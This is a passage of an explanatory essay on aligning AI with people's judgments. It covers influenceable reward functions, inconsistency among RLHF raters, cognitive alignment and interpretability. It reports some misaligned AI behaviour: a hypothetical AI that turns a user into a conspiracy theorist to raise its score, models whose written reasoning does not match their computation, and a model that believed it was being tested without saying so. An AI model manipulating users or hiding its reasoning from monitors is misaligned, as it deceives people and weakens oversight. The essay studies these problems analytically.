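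In the second study, with 322 people, the assessment came before any kidney decisions. Participants who read that they cared more about life expectancy than dependents chose the patient with the longer life expectancy 56% of the time, against 45% in a group with no assessment. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). In a third study, with 369 people, the figures were 45% and 40%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.15). Attributing the same assessment to "expert psychologists" raised the share to 60%, a clear effect. Telling people that they favored dependents had no statistically significant effect in any of the studies. In the second study, those participants chose the patient with the longer life expectancy 40% of the time, against 45% with no assessment, which could also easily be chance (p = 0.31).

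The evidence that fake AI feedback shifts kidney judgments is therefore suggestive at best. A newer experiment, *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), found a stronger influence using a different method. In it, 165 people judged moral dilemmas after seeing answers that contradicted common moral norms. An AI that explained its answers swayed participants about as much as a human majority did. That experiment measured conformity to an AI's opinion, whereas Chan and colleagues gave people false information about themselves.

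Such influence complicates the choice between earlier and later judgments, since an AI could satisfy the later ones by changing them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem mathematically. A person's state of mind, θ, includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and determines the function R_θ used to score the AI's actions. Those actions can change θ. A designer who wants the AI to maximize the total score must therefore decide which θ to use for scoring each step.

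In one hypothetical example, Bob dislikes conspiracy content and gives being shown it a score of −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives it +100. If each showing is scored by Bob's views at the time, three steps of this content total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. An AI that maximizes this total will therefore convert Bob whenever it has at least three steps.

| Whose judgment does the scoring | What can go wrong |
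|---|---|
| The person's at the start | The AI can lock in views that the person would have outgrown |
| The person's at each moment | The AI can gain by making the person easier to please |
| The person's at the end | The AI can gain from any influence that the person later approves of |
| An ideal version of the person's | Someone has to decide which version is ideal |

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives. Each one either permits influence that people may not want or makes the AI too cautious to be useful. The most cautious objective lets the AI act only in ways that every possible version of the person would like at least as much as the AI doing nothing. In Bob's case, the AI would do nothing. An AI adviser that followed this principle might give a surgeon advice only when models of the surgeon's earlier and later judgments agreed. It would tend to give none on close calls,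 where a second opinion is most useful.

These toy examples prove that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. They also reinforce the point about choice data, because the same numbers can describe a welcome change if the conspiracy theories are replaced with something worth learning.

### Inconsistent raters in RLHF

The comparisons and ratings used to train chatbots usually come from a single sitting, so developers rarely learn how stable they are. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for inconsistency in two datasets that allow some checking. In one of them, PRISM, a rater scored the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot at 10, 50 and 100 on separate occasions. The researchers classify this as a "non-attitude", an answer from someone who has no opinion to report, which they distinguish from a preference constructed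 on the spot. Another rater gave 87 and then 54 to a chatbot's neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model, perhaps because the reply seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to an AI from 0 to 100. Li and colleagues treat disagreement as useful information about the raters' values, but Ghafouri and colleagues ask whether some of the ratings express values at all. They judged three pairs of requests to be equivalent in meaning, yet 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

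They then measured each rater's inconsistency by comparing how much the rater's scores varied within a harm theme with how much they varied across random sets of requests. The more consistent half of raters rated requests 13 points more harmful on average. According to the paper, filtering out the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests.

The appendix suggests a smaller effect. In simulations that drew five raters at a time, using only the consistent half of the raters changed the verdict for 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%). Using only the inconsistent half changed it for another 11. The published figure matches the sum of these counts, 28 out of 150, but only the first count measures the effect of filtering out inconsistent raters.

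Another problem with the inconsistency score is that a careful rater should give different scores to requests on the same theme, because Li and colleagues deliberately wrote requests that ranged from harmless to clearly harmful. Some of the raters the filter removes may be contradicting themselves, but others may be drawing distinctions that the stricter raters do not.

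## Should an AI match a person's reasoning or only their choices?

In their 2026 position paper at ICML, a machine learning conference, Keswani and colleagues argue that some AI systems should match a person's reasons as well as their choices. They call this goal cognitive alignment. A cognitively aligned AI reasons as its user does, or would want to, and reports that reasoning truthfully. A record of answers cannot show whether a rater is careless or discerning, or whether a surgeon has changed their mind or is only tired, but knowing their reasons might settle these questions.

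### The argument for matching reasons

Suppose a hospital requires a physician to let an AI allocate kidneys on their behalf. One AI decides the way the physician would when calm and rested. Another makes similar decisions by a method the physician understands but finds foreign. Keswani and colleagues expect many people to prefer the first if the two are about equally accurate.

Their argument is that some people, organizations or governments may let an AI make high-stakes decisions for them only if it reasons as they would with enough time and information. Current training methods do not reliably produce such an AI. The field should therefore develop methods that do, because otherwise some useful systems will go unused, however accurately they predict people's choices.

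Keswani and colleagues want the new methods to complement existing ones, and they do not claim that a cognitively aligned AI is always best, even when the stakes are high. They also do not endorse handing high-stakes decisions to AI. Their survey included questions about medical rationing and missile targets, but they state that the answers do not show that cognitive alignment is enough to justify using AI for those decisions.

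Keswani and colleagues cite earlier evidence for the claim about delegation. In one study, dermatologists trusted a melanoma-detecting AI more when its explanations overlapped more with their own. The overlap may also mean that the AI and the doctor reached the same diagnosis, so it is hard to say how much of the trust came from the reasoning. In another study, military triage experts were more willing to delegate to an AI they thought made medical decisions as they would. Keswani's team knew of no earlier study that had directly asked people whether they want AI to think like them, so they ran one.

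### What people said they wanted

They recruited 150 people in the United States through Prolific and analyzed the answers of 142, after dropping the fastest and slowest. Participants read about three kinds of AI. A "process-hidden" AI could not accurately explain its output. A "machine-reasoning" AI explained itself accurately, but its reasoning was very different from the participant's own and could feel foreign. A "human-reasoning" AI also explained itself accurately, and its designers meant it to mirror "how a thoughtful, informed person would approach the problem."

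Among participants, 86.6% could imagine a scenario in which they would prefer the human-reasoning AI if all three AIs were equally accurate. That is easy to do, since one scenario is enough. When participants then chose between the three for 16 tasks, a statistically significant majority picked the human-reasoning AI for five, including advice on moral dilemmas, medical allocation, bail and military targeting. They leaned toward machine reasoning for fixing software, assessing investment risk and flagging credit card fraud.

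The question's wording favors the human-reasoning AI. Respondents could choose it because they want careful reasoning, without wanting an AI that thinks as they do, since a thoughtful, informed person may reason quite differently from them. The results show a preference for human-like reasoning in some fields, but they are weaker evidence that people want an AI to match them personally.

A better test came in a later question, where participants ranked six AI systems for kidney allocation and for self-driving cars in unavoidable crashes. This time, the human-reasoning systems mirrored how the participant would want to decide with enough time and information. Participants tended to rank first a human-reasoning system that was easy to understand and that they could modify. The same system came second when they could not modify it, ahead of an understandable, modifiable system that reasoned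 differently. They apparently valued familiar reasoning more than the ability to modify the system. But every human-reasoning system on the list was easy to understand, so the ranking cannot show whether people would give up some clarity to get reasoning closer to their own.

Participants also rated how much five qualities would increase their trust in an AI, once for low-stakes situations and once for high-stakes ones. On a scale from 0 to 5, every quality mattered more when the stakes were high:

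| Quality of the AI | Average increase in rating |
|---|---|
| Gives a clear explanation | 0.80 |
| Corrects the user's systematic errors or biases | 0.76 |
| Is accurate and reliable | 0.65 |
| Lets the user adjust its strategy | 0.55 |
| Decides as the user would with enough time and information | 0.37 |

The desire for an AI that decides as the user would rose the least with higher stakes, which seem to do more to make people want explanations and corrections. Even so, in the kidney and car scenarios, over a quarter of participants called this similarity essential, and another quarter called it very desirable. The survey item is also ambiguous, because an AI that "makes decisions in a similar way" could reason like the user or reach the same verdicts.

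The survey by Keswani and colleagues supports the claim that many people would prefer a cognitively aligned AI, but it remains a conjecture that some will accept nothing else. Participants did not have to delegate anything, and the researchers did not ask whether they would refuse an accurate AI that reasoned differently. Because the survey stipulated equal accuracy, it also doesn't show how many extra mistakes people would accept in return for familiar reasoning.

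### Two faults in current methods

Keswani and colleagues fault current methods of aligning AI with people because nobody can verify the AI's explanations and the AI does not reason as its user does.

Verification requires a faithful explanation, one that describes the process that actually produced the decision. RLHF and DPO fit neural networks to people's choices, and the resulting models have no readable rule to check an explanation against. Researchers can estimate which facts most affected a particular output, but these estimates don't fully explain how the network produced it.

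Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, seems more promising because it starts from written principles, but these shape the model only indirectly. The model criticizes and revises its own answers according to the principles, and developers train it on the results. If it later cites a rule of fairness to justify a kidney decision, nobody can be sure that the rule influenced the decision or would do so in an unfamiliar case. Written chains of reasoning, in which a model writes out its steps before answering, have a similar weakness. Keswani and colleagues cite Fazl Barez and colleagues (2025), who found that these chains often differ from the computation that produced the answer.

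A model can be easy to interpret and still misdescribe how a person reasons. Anyone can read the weights of a linear utility model, but it will misdescribe a person who cares only whether a patient has any dependents, not how many. A model may also reason as a person does but be too opaque for anyone to confirm it. Some people have fine-tuned a language model to think like them and are fairly satisfied with the result, although they can't check whether it reaches its answers as they would.

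### Can interpretability research fix the first fault?

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, made progress in 2026 that bears on verification. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool built from two copies of a language model. The first turns the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, into text. The second tries to reconstruct the numbers from the text alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction, so the text has to carry information about the activity. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and the researchers corroborated these findings by other methods.

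However, training does not directly reward the text for being true, and the text describes what the model represents at one moment rather than the rule behind a decision. Such a tool might reveal that an AI advising on kidney allocation had represented a patient's race, even though its explanation mentioned only waiting time. It would take further experiments to prove that race had changed the decision, and it would be even harder to prove that race never would. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report another tool, which reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier tools, but they present it as preliminary.

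A model's written reasoning may be getting less informative. Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks, toward tools that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Google DeepMind's team had already given up "ambitious reverse-engineering" for more practical goals, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

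The first fault is therefore less absolute than when Keswani and colleagues described it, because researchers can now catch some unfaithful explanations. But they still cannot certify that an explanation is faithful, and a surgeon would need that assurance before delegating to an AI because of how it reasons.

### A model built to be readable

The alternative is to use a model whose reasoning is visible from the start. Cousins and colleagues designed a two-stage model of this kind for pairwise comparisons. In the first stage, learned rules process each feature. A rule might ignore a feature, count it only above a threshold, or give each extra unit less weight than the last. In the second, a fixed rule such as the Bradley-Terry formula combines the results to produce a choice.

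This is enough to model a person who cares whether a patient has dependents but not how many. The rule for dependents can give 0 points for none and 1 point for one or more, while each year of life gained adds 0.2 points. A patient with one dependent then beats a patient with none who would gain three more years, because the dependent adds 1 point and the extra years add only 0.6. If one patient has two dependents and the other has one, both get 1 point for dependents, so the patient who would gain three more years wins.

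Cousins and colleagues derive the model from five axioms about how choices should behave:

- The order in which two patients appear makes no difference.
- The probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C determine the probability of choosing A over C.
- For any patient and any probability between 0 and 1, there is some other patient over whom the first would be chosen with that probability. (This is a technical condition.)
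- If two features of a patient change, the effects of the separate changes determine their joint effect.
- A looser version of the previous axiom exempts certain "context" features, which may alter how the others count.

The first three axioms imply that every patient has a single score and that only the difference between two scores matters. The fourth makes the score a sum of functions, one for each feature. The linear model is the special case in which every function is a straight line. Under the fifth axiom, the functions can change with the context. In the model fitted to one real participant, for example, life years affected the score only for patients without dependents.

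The researchers call their axioms weaker than the classical ones, but together they still exclude some ways of deciding. One is to count how many features favor each patient and pick the patient with more. With three features, A can beat B on two of them, B can beat C on two, and C can beat A on two, and no scores can reproduce this cycle. The two-stage model predicted four of five simulated decision makers better than a linear model and a neural network did. The exception was the one who counted features, which may be because the axioms exclude that rule.

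The tests on real people used answers from the study of stability by Boerstler and colleagues. Cousins and colleagues fitted separate models to each person, trained them on 70% of the answers and tested them on the rest. The table shows the average share of choices that each type of model predicted correctly:

| Model | First study (15 people) | Second study (40 people) | Simulated (5 decision makers) |
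|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (logistic) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Smooth curve for each feature | 87% | 84% | 88% |
| Two-stage | 90% | 90% | 89% |

With real participants, the two-stage model tied with the linear model in one study and led by one percentage point in the other. Most features in these studies took only three values, such as zero, one or two dependents, so a curve could do little better than a straight line.

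Near-equal accuracy makes it harder to show that a model is faithful to a person's reasoning. For one simulated decision maker, the researchers knew the true rule, and the model correctly found the jumps at the first dependent and at six years of waiting. The true rule is unknown for real people, so if a linear model and a two-stage model predict someone's choices equally well, researchers cannot tell from the choices which model resembles the person's reasoning. Keswani and colleagues suggest gathering other evidence, such as which facts people look at first, what they say while deciding, and whether their choices change when a researcher alters only a feature they had said was important.

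Cousins and colleagues have not yet tested whether users understand or trust the models. They also acknowledge that their axioms describe an ideal process from which people sometimes depart. So even if a model fit perfectly, it would be unclear whether it described how someone decides or an idealized version of that process.

### Accuracy, data and self-knowledge

Some critics think that trust in AI should depend mainly on how well it performs, so matching people's judgments is enough. Keswani and colleagues agree that accuracy is among the most important criteria and that many applications need nothing more. Accuracy is enough for weather forecasts, for example, because anyone can check them the next day. But no later event shows who should have received a kidney, so developers can only measure how often the AI agrees with the user in the cases they test. Two systems that agree with the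 user equally often in those cases may still disagree with each other in a new one, and knowing the AI's reasons helps the user anticipate where that will happen.

Another objection is that a model restricted to human-like reasoning will be less accurate. Keswani and colleagues see no reason in principle why it must be, and they point to the two-stage model, which lost no accuracy. This is a fair reply for choices between patients described by four or five features. It is much weaker for a chatbot, because nobody has a comparable list of features or a readable model that performs as well as a neural network.

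Modeling even one person also takes a lot of data. The participants whose answers Cousins and colleagues used each gave more than 300 usable answers on average, about a few features and a single kind of decision. If developers start with narrow tasks and ask for reasons, as proposed, Keswani and colleagues hope that general patterns in how people decide will emerge and reduce the data needed elsewhere. They concede that existing models of human decisions, which psychologists and economists have built for tasks such as gambling, tend to transfer poorly from one domain to another.

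When people are asked for their reasons, the reasons they give may not fit their choices. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices imply. Machine learning has usually relied on revealed preferences. Keswani and colleagues imagine a hiring manager who values educational diversity but keeps choosing graduates of elite universities. They argue that an AI acting for the manager must follow reasoning that the manager endorses. They suggest showing the manager the conflict and asking whether to change the model or the decision.

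They admit there is little evidence about how best to do this. The manager might deny a real bias, or invent a flattering explanation that the AI then adopts. The proposal also changes what counts as accuracy. If the manager rejects the preference for elite universities and the AI drops it, the AI will predict the manager's past choices less well because the correction worked. Tests that score a model by how well it predicts choices, like those of the two-stage model, would count this as a failure.

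### When the user is wrong

An AI that reasons like its user may also copy the user's faults. The condition "with enough time and information" removes some of these, such as those caused by fatigue or ignorance, but not a prejudice the user would still hold when rested and fully informed.

Keswani and colleagues would let users flag reasoning that they want the AI to avoid, which helps only with faults that users recognize. They also suggest that some limits should be firm, citing research on military medics. The medics were willing to delegate triage to colleagues whose tolerance for personal risk differed somewhat from their own. But those who ignored group membership in their own decisions were often unwilling to delegate to someone who favored in-group patients. An aligned AI could likewise vary within a range on some matters and have firm limits on others. However, these medics were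 applying their own standards. A medic who favored the in-group might want an AI that did the same, and the definition of cognitive alignment does not rule this out.

Similarity has another drawback when the AI is only an adviser. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg wanted the groggy surgeon to gain confidence when the model agreed, but a model that shares the surgeon's blind spots will also agree with the mistakes they cause. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with a different approach can catch errors that people miss, though they note mixed evidence on whether teams of people and such AIs perform better. The survey participants valued both an AI that decides as they would and one that corrects their biases.

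### Reasonableness as a rival standard

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), propose a standard that does not depend on the user. They reviewed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models and found that 52 compared the models' judgments with reference answers, often from paid online workers. They consider this a mistake for most hard moral questions, because reasonable people disagree about them and no correct answer is available. Pooling people's judgments does not solve this, because the combined judgments can be inconsistent.

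An alternative proposal is that an AI should be reasonable, as people in a diverse society ask each other to be. A reasonable AI reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, justifies them with adequate reasons, treats morally similar cases alike, and makes only reasonable mistakes. People can predict how such an AI will respond to moral reasons, which helps them cooperate with it even when they disagree.

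Both standards require truthful explanations, so the first of the two faults is a problem for either. Snoswell and colleagues want an AI's justifications to be the real grounds for its verdicts, but none of the 69 papers had tested whether they were. The second fault matters much less to Snoswell and colleagues. They could count an AI as reasonable even if it weighed waiting time and life years in a way that no surgeon would, and they would count a perfect copy of a prejudiced surgeon as unreasonable.

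The two ideas can be combined. Snoswell and colleagues want users or communities to be able to steer an AI toward their own moral views, within reasonable bounds. An AI advising on who gets a kidney could then count a patient's dependents for one surgeon and ignore them for another, but refuse to count race for either. Someone would still have to set those bounds. Criminal records would be a harder case than race, since the Duke team's early participants disagreed about whether to count them.

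Which standard should take priority depends partly on whom the AI has to satisfy. A surgeon deciding whether to delegate to an AI has good reason to ask whether it thinks as they do. The patient who does not get the kidney has no particular interest in that, and would want to know whether the stated reasons were good and whether they actually led to the decision.
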